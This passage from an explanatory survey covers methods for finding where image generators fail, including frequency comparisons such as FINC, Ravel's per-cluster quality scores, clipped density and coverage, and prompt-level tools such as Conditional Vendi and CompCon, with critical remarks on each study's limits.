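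A large η limits the search to types that are almost absent from the generated images. Suppose 1% of the real photographs show a microphone and η is 10. If 0.05% of the generated images show one, the eigenvalue is 0.01 − 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 and the search finds the type. If 0.2% do, the eigenvalue is negative and the search misses it, even though the generator produces only a fifth as many microphone images as it should.

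Zhang and colleagues used η = 10 to look for types of face that LDM had missed, and found people with microphones, round hats and black uniform hats. They first used the real photographs as the reference set, then used images from three other generators in their place and found similar gaps. The second comparison shows that other models trained on the same photographs did learn these types, so the training data probably isn't the cause.

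### FINC and large sets of images

KEN uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of images, because the arrows for this similarity have infinitely many coordinates and can't be computed with directly. With n images in each set, the table has 2n rows and 2n columns, and the computation needed to find its eigenvalues grows with the cube of n. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 images in each set, which is only five per class for a dataset like ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

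Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, remove this limit with a method called FINC, which replaces the infinite arrows with short approximate ones, known as random Fourier features. They draw r random vectors ω₁, …, ω_r from a bell curve with variance 1/σ² in every direction. For each image x, they compute the cosine and sine of each ωᵢ·x and divide by √r, which gives a list of 2r numbers. Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product of the lists for two images x and y is

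(1/r) Σ cos(ωᵢ·(x − y)).

The average is close to 1 when the images are nearly identical, because every cosine is close to 1, and close to 0 when they are far apart, because the cosines are scattered between −1 and 1 and nearly cancel out. As r grows, the average approaches the similarity that KEN uses. With r = 2,000, the typical error for two distant images is about 0.016.

The algorithm then works as follows, with η again the threshold for how much more common a type must be:

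1. Draw the r random vectors and convert every embedding into its list of 2r numbers.
2. Go through the generated images once, averaging the products of these lists, to get an approximate C_X. Do the same with the reference images for C_Y.
3. Compute C_X − ηC_Y and find the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues.
4. For each eigenvector, score every image by how closely its list lines up with it, and display the images with the highest scores.

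With r = 2,000, the matrix has 4,000 rows and columns regardless of the number of images. An evaluator can also apply the scores to images that weren't part of the calculation, which KEN's table doesn't allow.

The paper's timings on a GPU, in seconds, show the difference. KEN is listed here in its faster version:

| Images in each set | KEN | FINC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
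| 10,000 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | out of memory | 15.0 |
| 250,000 | out of memory | 74.3 |

On an ordinary processor with more memory, KEN could handle 50,000 images, but it took three hours where FINC took ten minutes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of random vectors needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. But the guarantee is loose. For r = 2,000, η = 1 and 50,000 images in each set, it allows an error of about 2.3 at 95% confidence, even though the eigenvalues can't exceed 1. A better reason to use r = 2,000 is that they tested several values and this one kept the estimated error below 1%.

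### What FINC found

Zhang and colleagues first tested FINC on a problem with a known answer. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and kept one half grey as the reference set. In the other half, they coloured half of the images, using a different colour for each digit. FINC should therefore have found ten new types, each making up about 5% of that half. Its top ten types were the ten coloured digits. It did equally well on a collection of small pictures of clothes.

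This is a good check that the method works at all, but an easy one, because the new types are common and a colour difference is large when the embedding is just the pixels. It doesn't show whether FINC would find a type that makes up 0.1% of the images and differs only in the shape of a hand.

On ImageNet, they used DINOv2 embeddings to compare generators with the real photographs and with each other. Koalas, for example, were overrepresented in LDM's images relative to both the real photographs and other generators' images. This is odd, because LDM works from class labels and makes as many koalas as it is asked for. Its koalas may instead be too similar to each other, which would raise the eigenvalue as described above. Counting the koalas in both sets would show whether LDM actually makes too many.

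Some of the types FINC reports are very rare. In a comparison of face generators with η = 5, one type had an estimated frequency of 1.3 in 10,000 among StyleGAN-XL's images and 0.25 in 10,000 in the reference set. In 50,000 images, that would be six or seven faces compared with about one. Neither KEN nor FINC includes a significance test, so before acting on a difference this small, it would be sensible to draw new images, count those of that type, and apply the z-test from NDB.

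The results also depend on σ and the embedding. A small σ gives narrow types with very similar images, and a large σ gives broad ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for types that the text-to-image model GigaGAN overproduced. With two other embedding networks, the top two types were the same but the third was not.

### Using frequencies to find poor images

FINC can also help find bad images. The evaluator can use it to compare a single generator's low-scoring images with its high-scoring ones, instead of comparing generated images with real ones. If a type of image is much more common in the low-scoring set, the generator tends to do that type badly, at least as measured by the score.

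Suppose an evaluator ranks 50,000 images by some per-image score and keeps the bottom 20% and the top 20%, or 10,000 images each. If buses make up 10% of the bottom group and 1% of the top group, they get an eigenvalue of about 0.09, without anyone having to know in advance that buses were a problem.

Zhang and colleagues ranked images from three text-to-image models, GigaGAN, SDXL and Kandinsky, by CLIPScore, using captions from COCO. The high-scoring types included zebras, cats and dogs, and the low-scoring ones included buses and electronic devices. The researchers also ranked images from ImageNet generators by a memorisation score, which rises when an image is suspiciously close to a training photograph. This showed which types of picture the generators were most likely to have copied.

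A type can be overrepresented in the bottom 20% even if all its images are good, because every set of images has a bottom 20%. The score may also be unfair to some types. Many of COCO's captions for buses describe busy streets with signs and traffic, and CLIPScore may be low for any picture of such a scene, including a real photograph. Running the same comparison on the real photographs that the captions came from can help check this. If buses also end up at the bottom there, their low scores are more likely due to CLIPScore than to the generator.

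The zebra results show how much the choice of comparison matters. When Zhang and colleagues compared GigaGAN's images with COCO photographs by frequency, GigaGAN appeared to produce too few zebras, giraffes and trains. But zebras were also among the types with the best CLIPScores. Since the captions came from COCO, GigaGAN was presumably asked for plenty of zebras. It may have drawn animals that CLIP easily recognised as zebras but that didn't look enough like the real photographs to count as the same type.

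### Differences that depend on the prompt

Two text-to-image models can produce the same overall mix of images and still respond differently to every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a doctor and half for a nurse. Model A draws all doctors as men and all nurses as women, and model B does the reverse. Both models produce half men and half women, so if the embedding mainly captures the person's gender, KEN and FINC find no difference.

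*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) solves this by multiplying the similarity of two images by the similarity of their prompts. Two images then count as the same type only if both the pictures and the prompts are alike. In the example this gives four types. Model A produces two that model B never does, male doctors and female nurses, each with an eigenvalue of 0.5. The rest of the calculation is the same as in KEN, with a random projection to keep the matrices small. Without the projection, prompt and image embeddings of 512 numbers each would give a matrix with 262,144 rows.

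The method works for any model that takes prompts. When Lotfian and colleagues used it to compare the answers of two language models, it found a group of questions about who played a character where Qwen 3 kept answering "Morgan Freeman". As with KEN, though, a difference between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. Qwen 3 is obviously wrong in this case, but both models are wrong in the case of doctors and nurses.

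### The right frequency with bad images

A generator can produce every type of image at the right frequency and still produce bad images. If all its koalas have deformed faces but their embeddings stay in the koala cluster, the cluster contains the right number of images and NDB doesn't detect the problem. Subset scanning also misses it if the table records only that there is a koala. KEN and FINC respond only if the deformity moves the embeddings by a noticeable fraction of σ.

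Richardson and Weiss's own results are the clearest example. The Gaussian mixture that beat all the GANs on NDB makes visibly blurry faces. To measure this, they computed how much of each image's contrast is in fine detail, on a logarithmic scale where higher means sharper. Real CelebA photographs score −3.4. They also tried two ways of making the mixture's faces sharper, and both made NDB worse:

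| Model | Sharpness | Clusters that differ (%, K = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | −5.4 | 12 |
| Mixture, with detail added by a second network | −3.5 | 34 |
| Mixture, trained in the same way as a GAN | −3.8 | 30 |
| WGAN-GP | −3.9 | 32 |

Trained like a GAN, the mixture produced sharp faces but the wrong proportions of different types, as GANs do. The second network added detail to each face without changing its overall structure, so the proportions should have stayed about the same. Yet the NDB score got worse, with the share of clusters that differed almost tripling. Some of this increase probably comes from faces whose changed pixels moved them into another cluster without making them a different type of face.

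## Scoring quality and variety inside each cluster

Evaluators need to score the images in each cluster as well as count them, because a count doesn't show whether the images look right. Ravel, the 2023 Google Research system, scores the quality and variety of each cluster and then shows the images to a person. Assogba and colleagues built it because researchers usually inspect very few images. One expert they interviewed looked at about 64 images per check and never more than 100. Another looked at about 50 with a team and at least 200 alone. Ravel makes it practical to browse more than 100,000 images.

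### How Ravel works

Ravel compares two sets of images. Usually one is real and the other generated, but they can also come from two different models.

1. Ravel computes the Inception embedding of every image. Users can add other embeddings.
2. It groups all the images with k-means into 250, 500 or 1,000 clusters, as the user prefers.
3. It computes five measures for each cluster.
4. For each measure, it draws a chart in which every cluster is a dot, sorted from low to high.
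5. The user clicks on a dot and sees the cluster's images, with one set on the left and the other on the right.

The five measures are:

- the share of the cluster's images that come from the right-hand set, usually the generated one
- precision
- recall
- the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets within the cluster
- the median distance from the images to the cluster's centre, which is small when the images are alike

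The first measure is a simple version of the frequency counts in the previous section. The square of the fourth measure is the mean term of the cluster's FID.

The user can colour the dots in one measure's chart by another measure, which makes it easy to find clusters with, say, high recall but low precision. If the images have class labels, the user can also highlight every cluster that contains a given class. A large screen fits about 72 images from each set at once, so the user has to scroll through bigger clusters.

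### Why Ravel averages precision and recall

For precision, Ravel gives each generated image a yes-or-no score against the whole reference set, then averages these scores over the generated images in each cluster. For recall, it averages over the reference images in each cluster. The cluster scores therefore show exactly which clusters raise or lower the overall scores.

Computing FID inside each cluster would be much less reliable because FID is biased on small samples. In Chen's tests, even two sets of 2,000 real CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 24.3, and a cluster may have only 200 generated images. A ranking of clusters by FID would therefore partly reflect how many images they contain.

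Averaging has its own drawbacks. A ruined picture counts as realistic if it falls within the ball around any real image, even one in a different cluster. Precision is undefined for a cluster with no generated images, as is recall for a cluster with no reference images. Ravel's charts seem to show such clusters at or near zero, which matters in two of the three case studies below.

### Face paint and other hard faces

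Assogba and colleagues themselves made the discoveries in the case studies. For the first case study, they generated 60,000 faces with a GAN based on StyleGAN2 and compared them with 67,542 real faces from its training set. They used 250 clusters and examined the ten with the lowest precision.

All ten contained generated faces with obvious defects. The model had trouble with complex backgrounds, with portraits of more than one person, and with hands or microphones in front of the face. It also produced smears of colour where the real photographs had patterns in face paint.

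The ten clusters had about 4,234 generated images (7.1% of all generated images) and 2,718 real ones (4.0% of all real images), so the generator produced too many images there. This would be expected if flawed images resemble each other and fall into the same clusters.

Assogba and colleagues suggest that the model struggles with face paint because painted faces are rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the cluster sizes don't support it. The ten clusters average 272 real images each, close to the average of 270 across all 250 clusters. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so a cluster's size is a poor measure of how rare its most striking images are. Counting the painted faces in the training set would be a better test.

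### A collapse in the better model

The second case study compared two ImageNet generators, BigGAN and its deeper successor BigGAN-deep. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced both in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They reported FIDs of 8.7 for BigGAN and 5.7 for BigGAN-deep at the image size used here, so BigGAN-deep is clearly better by this score.

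Assogba and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each model and divided them into 500 clusters. Several clusters had a recall of zero. One of these contained 100 nearly identical images from BigGAN-deep and none from BigGAN. The images were supposed to show two classes, "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard", but the model had collapsed both onto a single poor image. In the other clusters with zero recall, BigGAN-deep had the same problem with the classes "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), "rapeseed", "cardoon", "chambered nautilus" and "odometer". BigGAN's images of all seven classes were varied.

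With 50 images per class, the seven classes make up 350 of BigGAN-deep's 50,000 images, or 0.7%. A better score on the other 99.3% can easily outweigh a collapse this small. However, Assogba and colleagues used versions of the two models from a different research project, so the published FIDs weren't measured on exactly the same networks. The original BigGAN-deep may not have collapsed on these classes.

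The keyboard cluster had zero recall because BigGAN's images were the reference set and the cluster contained none of them, so there was nothing to average. The share of images from BigGAN-deep, which was 100%, describes this cluster directly. Recall still correctly flagged the cluster, but a cluster of excellent images that only BigGAN-deep could make would also have had zero recall.

Precision also means something different when the reference set is another model's images. In a comparison with real photographs, low precision suggests poor images. Here it only means that BigGAN-deep's images differ from BigGAN's, possibly because they are better. Among 1,000 clusters, Assogba and colleagues looked for ones with high recall and fairly low precision, and found one of sea urchins. Both models drew the urchins well, but BigGAN-deep's had more colours, textures and poses. This fits the scores,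 because BigGAN-deep covered BigGAN's urchins (high recall) and also made others that BigGAN didn't (lower precision).

They also found signs that images of some classes take on properties of others. BigGAN's dishrags shared a cluster with its colourful handkerchiefs, and some of BigGAN-deep's rougher dishrags were in a cluster of doormats. Brock and colleagues had already seen this effect in a partly trained model. Sorting the images by label would hide it, since the dishrags and doormats would be in different groups.

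### Portraits that PULSE couldn't enlarge

The third case study tested PULSE, a program that enlarges small photographs. It searches the faces a generator can make for one that would look like the small photograph when shrunk. After its release, users found that it worked badly on people who weren't white.

Assogba and colleagues shrank 30,000 celebrity portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and used PULSE to restore them. Even with twice the default number of search steps, PULSE produced no output for 7,908 portraits, or 26%.

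With 250 clusters, many of the lowest-precision ones contained almost no PULSE images. These clusters, of 60 to 120 images each, showed people with hats or other headgear, sunglasses, heavy makeup or face paint, or a hand or microphone in front of the face. Another low-precision cluster grouped real people in glasses with distorted PULSE faces, which probably came from portraits with sunglasses. In the high-precision clusters, most of the good results were of young or middle-aged people with lighter skin.

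Assogba and colleagues conclude that PULSE struggles to produce any output for people with hats or sunglasses. That is probably right, but a cluster could also lack PULSE images for another reason. If PULSE restored a woman in a hat as a woman without one, her new portrait would land in a different cluster. Each output comes from a known portrait, so the researchers could settle this by counting how many portraits with hats produced an output. They could also check whether the distorted faces came from people in sunglasses.

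### The user study

Assogba and colleagues interviewed four experts about how they evaluate generators. All four relied on FID and were dissatisfied with it. Five experts, three of whom had been interviewed, then tried Ravel.

In the first task, the five experts judged whether BigGAN or BigGAN-deep made more varied sea urchins. The right cluster was already open and contained 39 of BigGAN's 50 urchins and 45 of BigGAN-deep's. All five chose BigGAN-deep, and they all started by comparing colours, poses and backgrounds in the pictures rather than looking at the scores. One said the result confirmed what they had expected, so knowing the models' reputations may have influenced the answers. In the second task, four of the five thought BigGAN-deep also made better golden retrievers, and the fifth didn't decide.

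Finding mode collapse was harder. Four of the five experts found at least one example by opening the clusters with the lowest recall. Four also opened the cluster of identical keyboards, but one of them didn't recognise it as mode collapse. Several had expected BigGAN to have the bigger problem because its sea urchins were less varied, but this wasn't true of the model as a whole.

The last task was to explore the StyleGAN2-based face model freely. Four of the five experts were surprised to notice that it couldn't generate face paint. One expert, who had helped train the model, discovered that it never generated a kind of fuzzy winter hat that was fairly common in the training photographs. Two doubted that Inception embeddings were suitable for faces.

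Several people independently found the face paint, which is a good sign. But the study involved only six people from one company, the sessions lasted an hour, and no task took more than 15 minutes. No comparison group used another tool, so we don't know how much faster or more accurate Ravel made anyone. Participants often tried to describe what the images in a cluster had in common, but didn't always succeed.

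### Scores without error bars

Ravel draws each cluster as a dot without an error bar and doesn't test whether differences could be due to chance. In a cluster with 50 images from each model, a precision of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.065, so the true value could easily be between 0.57 and 0.83. If two clusters score 0.65 and 0.75, the gap of 0.10 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.09.

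Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat the images as independent. Many generated images can fall in the ball of the same real image, so a different sample of real images would change the results for all of them together. Picking out the lowest dots also adds a selection effect.

None of this matters for the keyboards, since 100 identical images can't be a coincidence, but the position of a cluster in the middle of the chart may be mostly noise.

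### Fifteen simple checks

Using more images reduces the noise in precision and recall, but it doesn't fix their other flaws. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current measures of quality and variety are flawed. They run six pairs of measures through 15 simple checks on artificial data where the right answer is known. In one check, the real data has ten groups and the generator gradually drops nine of them.

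Every measure failed many checks, including when two datasets differed strongly in one dimension but matched in many others, because the matching dimensions outweighed the difference. A local defect in an image, such as a misshapen nose, might go undetected for the same reason if it changes only a small part of the embedding. Every measure also depended on the amount of data, and some still did at about 10,000 points. An evaluator who recalculated precision using only the data in each cluster would have far fewer points. Ravel avoids the most severe form of this problem by using the whole reference set.

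Räisä and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these measures to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful and that artificial data is simpler than real images, but they doubt that a measure that fails on simple data will work on complicated data. Ravel uses precision mainly to decide which clusters a person should look at first, not to judge the model in absolute terms, so a wrong score often wastes only a few minutes. The more serious risk is that a bad cluster gets a good score and nobody looks at it.

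### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces two measures that build on density and coverage. To compute density, each real image is given a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. A generated image's score is the number of these balls that contain it, divided by k. An image in a crowded area can score above 1 and offset a bad one in the average. For example, if k is 2, two good images that are each inside three balls score 3/2 each, and a bad image inside none scores 0, so the average is a perfect 1.

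Clipped Density caps each image's score at 1, which lowers this average to 2/3. It also caps every ball's radius at the median, so unusual real images can't have very large ones. Finally, it divides by the score that real images get when each is tested against the others.

The limit on the radius can change a generator's score greatly. ResFlow, a CIFAR-10 generator, had a density of 2.47, the highest of the 13 that Salvy and colleagues tested. Of the 50,000 real images, 48,373 had no ResFlow image in their balls, while four had more than 10,000 each. Those four were odd pictures, including a horse that seems to have two legs and a cat hidden against a background of its own colour. With the smaller balls, ResFlow's score dropped to 0.00.

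Clipped Coverage measures variety. It counts the generated images in each real image's ball, divides by k, and again caps the result at 1. If k is 5 and the ball contains two generated images, the real image scores 2/5, whereas ordinary coverage would count it as fully covered. Salvy and colleagues then rescale the average score so that it falls linearly as they replace good images with noise.

They also ran the new measures through the 15 checks. Fourteen of these test whether a measure responds correctly to a change, and 13 test whether it comes close to 0 or 1 when it should. The table gives the number of passes:

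| Measure | Correct response (of 14) | Correct extremes (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 | 3 |
| Density | 8 | 7 |
| Clipped Density | 9 | 8 |
| Recall | 5 | 2 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 |
| Clipped Coverage | 7 | 6 |

The new measures are better than precision and recall, but they still fail many checks. Clipped Coverage narrowly failed two, scoring 0.947 and 0.941 where the check required 0.95. An older pair, probabilistic precision and recall, gave the correct response just as often as the new measures (9 and 7 times), though each passed only two of the checks on extremes.

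Salvy and colleagues say that their scores have an absolute meaning, so that a set scoring 0.4 is as good as one with 40% good images and 60% bad ones. "Bad" here means pure noise, which falls outside every ball, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that people would reject 60% of the pictures. The best generators for CIFAR-10 and for faces scored about 0.4. The scores had correlations above 0.8 with human judgements on three collections of images but no significant correlation for faces, which is a good reason to look at the faces in a cluster whatever its score.

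One of their tests also shows why scoring by cluster helps. They added trucks to a set of real CIFAR-10 images but not to the generated set, and Clipped Coverage fell slightly even when there were very few trucks. The largest share tested was about 25 trucks among 20,000 real images, so missing them all can lower an average by only about 0.001. In a separate test with 50,000 ImageNet images, the score varied by several times that amount from one sample to another, so the drop from the trucks was visible only because the other images stayed the same. If the trucks had their own cluster, its coverage would be close to zero.

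### Which measure detects which failure

Chen's detection tests are useful here because the samples had only 200 real and 200 altered embeddings, about as many as a cluster. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each measure detected a change to CIFAR-10 embeddings:

| Change | Density | Recall | Coverage | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings 5% closer to their average | 96 | 68 | 18 | 97 |
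| Random noise added | 86 | 26 | 39 | 68 |
| All embeddings shifted | 15 | 5 | 10 | 91 |
| Two of ten classes missing | 6 | 10 | 86 | 85 |

Density, which is meant to measure quality, was much better than recall or coverage at detecting a loss of variety. This is probably because embeddings that move towards the centre land inside more balls. Coverage was good at detecting missing classes and poor at everything else. No single measure would be enough inside a cluster, and a high score on one rules out only the failures it can detect.

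Several newer papers examine why the balls cause problems. *GICDM* (2026) studies hubness, the tendency of a few points to be near neighbours of a great many others when embeddings have many dimensions. It explains that a generated image that is one of these points can cover many real images and inflate the coverage score. In other areas, generated images get a quality score of zero because hardly any point has them as neighbours. A whole cluster in such an area may look bad even if its images are good.

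*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) replaces the generated images with real ones and varies their number. With more images, each reference image should have a closer match, so variety scores should improve, but the scores based on balls didn't respond correctly. The paper instead uses the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each image in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. An evaluator could also average these distances over a cluster.

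Low recall can also come from either mode dropping or mode collapse. *CADMA* (2026) criticises single recall scores for this reason and adds a separate score for each problem. In Ravel, the number of generated images in a cluster already helps distinguish the two, because low recall in a cluster with many generated images suggests collapse.

*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) doesn't use balls. It estimates a ratio between 0 and 2 at each point in the space of images. The ratio is near 0 where the generator makes images but there are hardly any real ones, and near 2 where the generator misses real images. Averaging the ratio over a cluster could hide a problem because values near 0 and near 2 could cancel out. A histogram of the ratios would show both.

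None of these quality scores goes down when a generator copies its training photographs, and a cluster full of copies would have perfect precision. Ravel doesn't measure copying, and one participant in the user study suggested adding a search for the nearest real image. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical scans, assesses memorisation separately from quality and coverage.

### Scoring one image at a time

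A different approach is to score how natural each image looks by itself and average the scores over the cluster. An early example came from Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Anomaly Score*, who noticed that embeddings behave differently around real images than around unnatural ones. Their score for a single image uses two measurements:

- *Complexity*. Add the same faint noise to the image ten times in a row and measure how much the path of the embedding bends. The path tends to bend more for real images.
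- *Vulnerability*. Change the pixels very slightly, in whatever way moves the embedding most, and measure how far it moves. It tends to move further for unnatural images.

The anomaly score is vulnerability divided by complexity, so a high score suggests an unnatural image. To test it, Hwang and colleagues picked 20 generated faces at each of five levels of the score and asked 14 people whether each face looked natural. A majority judged 75% of the faces natural at the lowest level and 25% at the highest, with a steady decline in between. The realism score, the graded version of precision, stayed between 1.01 and 1.04 across all five levels.

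This comparison favours the anomaly score, because Hwang and colleagues chose faces that cover the full range of that score but not of the realism score. The realism score might also have done well if they had picked faces with very high and very low realism scores.

The anomaly score would also be hard to compare between clusters. With one of the embedding networks, the average vulnerability was 18.3 for real faces and 19.2 for generated ones, but 24.6 for real CIFAR-10 images and 11.7 for real ImageNet photographs. The average therefore varied more with the type of picture than with whether it was real, though CIFAR-10's tiny images may explain some of this.

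More recent work often uses a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, to grade the image. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instructs such a model to score each image from 1 to 5 based on visible defects and to ignore the prompt. The lowest score is only for blank or nearly blank images, so even a badly deformed face should get at least 2. A cluster's average would therefore understate how bad its worst images are, and the share of images scoring 2 or less would be more informative.

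Other researchers train scoring models on human ratings. The 2025 paper *RAISE* (unrelated to the image-revising method of the same name) is about how realistic individual images look. It notes that most quality models for generated images score how well an image matches its prompt. It also describes a dataset with separate ratings for technical quality and for whether the content makes sense. Inside a cluster of dog images, separate ratings would help distinguish blurry dogs from sharp dogs with five legs.

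Scores for single images can't measure variety, so an evaluator who uses them also needs to measure recall or coverage, or compare the images side by side.

### Comparing each cluster with real images

Precision tends to be too high for rare kinds of image, such as painted faces, because the balls around them are so large. This makes the low precision of the face paint cluster more convincing, but high precision in a rare cluster is weak evidence of quality. Clipped Density shrinks these large balls, so it may score rare images too low. Even real photographs of painted faces may fall outside the smaller balls and score badly.

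An evaluator can correct for both by setting aside some real images, scoring them the same way as the generated ones, and comparing the two within each cluster. Suppose generated painted faces have a precision of 0.60 and real ones 0.65, while generated ordinary portraits have a precision of 0.80 and real ones 0.95. The generator falls short by 0.05 on painted faces and by 0.15 on ordinary portraits, although sorting by the generated images' precision alone would rank painted faces as worse. With 100 real and 100 generated images in each cluster, the gap for painted faces is smaller than its standard error of 0.07 and could easily be chance. The gap for ordinary portraits is more than three times its standard error, so the evaluator should inspect that cluster first.

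## Finding and naming the prompts on which text-to-image models fail

For a text-to-image model, a region can be a set of prompts, such as all requests for a nurse, or a set of images, such as all pictures with flames. It can also be defined by both, such as pictures with flames that the model made from prompts about sadness. The combination is often the most informative, because flames are a problem only if the user didn't request them.

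The benchmark categories described earlier are sets of prompts that people chose in advance. Evaluators can also group prompts automatically, compare how two models respond to the same prompts, or write new prompts wherever a model seems to fail.

### Hard prompts and weak models

A low score may only mean that the prompts are hard. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure, and people judged the images that five open models made from them. All five models, including SDXL, scored 0% on counting. SDXL passes 39% of GenEval's counting prompts, so its zero on FineGRAIN is largely due to harder prompts. Hayes and colleagues find that SDXL does much worse once a prompt asks for more than a few objects.

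They also varied the length of the text that a model had to write in the picture. A token is a word or part of one:

| Length of text | Flux | SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 84% | 92% |
| 10 tokens | 40% | 28% |
| 20 tokens | 4% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 0% | 0% |

A score for "text rendering" therefore depends mostly on how long the texts are. Which of the two models scores higher also changes with length, although both gaps could be due to chance if there were about 25 prompts at each length.

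Comparing several models on the same prompts helps separate the two explanations. Flux had the best average of the five models (51%, next best 40%), but it passed only 25% of the prompts with a negation, while three of the others each passed 46%. Difficulty can't explain that gap, since the prompts were the same. It could still be luck, because there were only 28 of these prompts, and Flux passed 7 while the other three each passed 13.

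The wording of a prompt can also cause a failure. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) presents a method for rewriting a failed prompt according to what went wrong. Rewriting worked best for missing objects and actions, and worst for rendered text. Most of the remaining failures involved counting, rare poses or long texts, and the paper attributes these to the generator. Rewording a failed prompt is therefore an easy first check on whether the wording caused the failure.

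### Variety within a group of similar prompts

A model given 1,000 different prompts will produce varied images even if it draws each thing the same way every time. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) separates the variety due to the prompts from the variety the model adds.

They start from the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct types of image a set contains. It uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of n images, where each image has similarity 1 to itself. Dividing the table by n gives eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1, and the score is

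Vendi = exp(Σ λᵢ log(1/λᵢ)).

If a set has four equally common types, with similarity 1 within a type and 0 between types, there are four eigenvalues of 1/4 and the score is 4.

For the conditional version, Jalali and colleagues multiply the similarity of each pair of images by the similarity of their prompts, as PromptSplit also does. They then divide the Vendi score of this combined table by the Vendi score of the prompts alone. Suppose there are four kinds of prompt and the model draws three distinct types of image for each. The combined table has a score of 12 and the prompts have a score of 4, so the result is 12/4 = 3. If the model draws only one type of image for each kind of prompt, the result is 4/4 = 1, although the ordinary Vendi score of the images is 4.

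They tested this with SDXL pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts left the animal unnamed ("An animal is drinking from a river"), and the other named it ("A wolf is drinking from a river"). Adding more kinds of animal raised the ordinary score for both sets, but it clearly raised the conditional score only for the prompts that didn't name the animal.

The same mathematics can group the prompts. Each leading eigenvector of the table of similarities between prompts gives large weights to prompts with similar meanings, so an evaluator can measure the variety of the images within each group. With 10,000 prompts written by GPT-4o, PixArt-α's images scored 82.8 for variety on dogs but only 21.3 on airplanes. Jalali and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs are unbalanced across prompts. The subjects themselves may explain some of the gap, because dogs also scored higher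 with SDXL and FLUX, and real photographs of airplanes probably vary less than those of dogs.

Scoring groups of prompts separately matters because the overall score can hide a failure in a small group. The Conditional-RKE variant replaces the formula above with 1/Σλᵢ². If the groups are well separated, the reciprocal of the overall score is an average of the reciprocals of the group scores, weighted by the square of each group's share of the prompts. Suppose one group has 90% of the prompts, another has 10%, and both score 5. If the generator then produces only one image for the small group, that group's score falls to 1, but the overall score falls only to 4.8.

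These scores need many images, so they are rough for small groups. On COCO, the original conditional score was still changing at 25,000 images, while Conditional-RKE and a version that uses only the largest eigenvalues settled before 15,000. *Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2025) instead removes the prompt's influence from the image's CLIP embedding before measuring variety.

### Finding what one model adds

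PromptSplit finds groups of prompts to which two models respond differently. Lotfian and colleagues used it to compare PixArt-Σ with SDXL on nine occupations. The models differed most on nurses and only slightly on judges, and for carpenters and teachers they differed in the age or gender of the people shown. But someone had to look at the pictures to see what the differences were.

Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, automate this step with a method called CompCon. It first looks for attributes that model A adds and model B doesn't:

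1. Generate three images per prompt with each model.
2. For each of 50 prompts, put A's images in one row and B's in another, and ask a vision-language model (GPT-4o) what appears more in A's row.
3. Check each suggested attribute on all the prompts, using the CLIP similarity s between the attribute's name and the images. A prompt counts as *diverging* if s(A) > t and s(A) − s(B) > δ.
4. Rank the attributes by their share of diverging prompts, and merge synonyms such as "fire" and "flames".

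With t = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a prompt diverges on flames if A's images score 0.27 and B's images score 0.18. If B's score is 0.24 instead, the prompt doesn't diverge, because B's images show flames nearly as clearly as A's.

The second half of the method looks for the kind of prompt that triggers the attribute:

1. Show a language model 25 diverging and 25 non-diverging prompts, and ask what only the diverging ones have in common.
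2. Have it write 25 new prompts that fit its description but don't mention the attribute.
3. Generate images from these with both models, and count the prompts that diverge.
4. Add the new prompts to the two lists and repeat. At the end, keep the description with the highest share of diverging prompts.

Nobody knows the full list of differences between two real models, so Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark with 60 artificial ones. For the difference "neon colours in peaceful scenes", they wrote 50 prompts for peaceful scenes and a second version of each that also asked for neon colours. One model drew both versions, which simulated two models that differ in a known way. They mixed in 200 unrelated prompts with no systematic difference. GPT-4o then graded each method's answers as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0):

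| Task | Method | First answer | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the attribute | CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | Phrase counts | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| | Language model alone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Describing the prompts | CompCon, five rounds | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| | CompCon, one round | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | Phrase counts | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| | Language model alone | 0.03 | 0.28 |

All three baselines work from captions of the images. VisDiff is an earlier method for describing how two sets of images differ. The phrase counts find phrases more common in one set of captions (or prompts) than in the other, and the last baseline gives a language model the captions. Captions leave out small details, which probably explains much of CompCon's lead.

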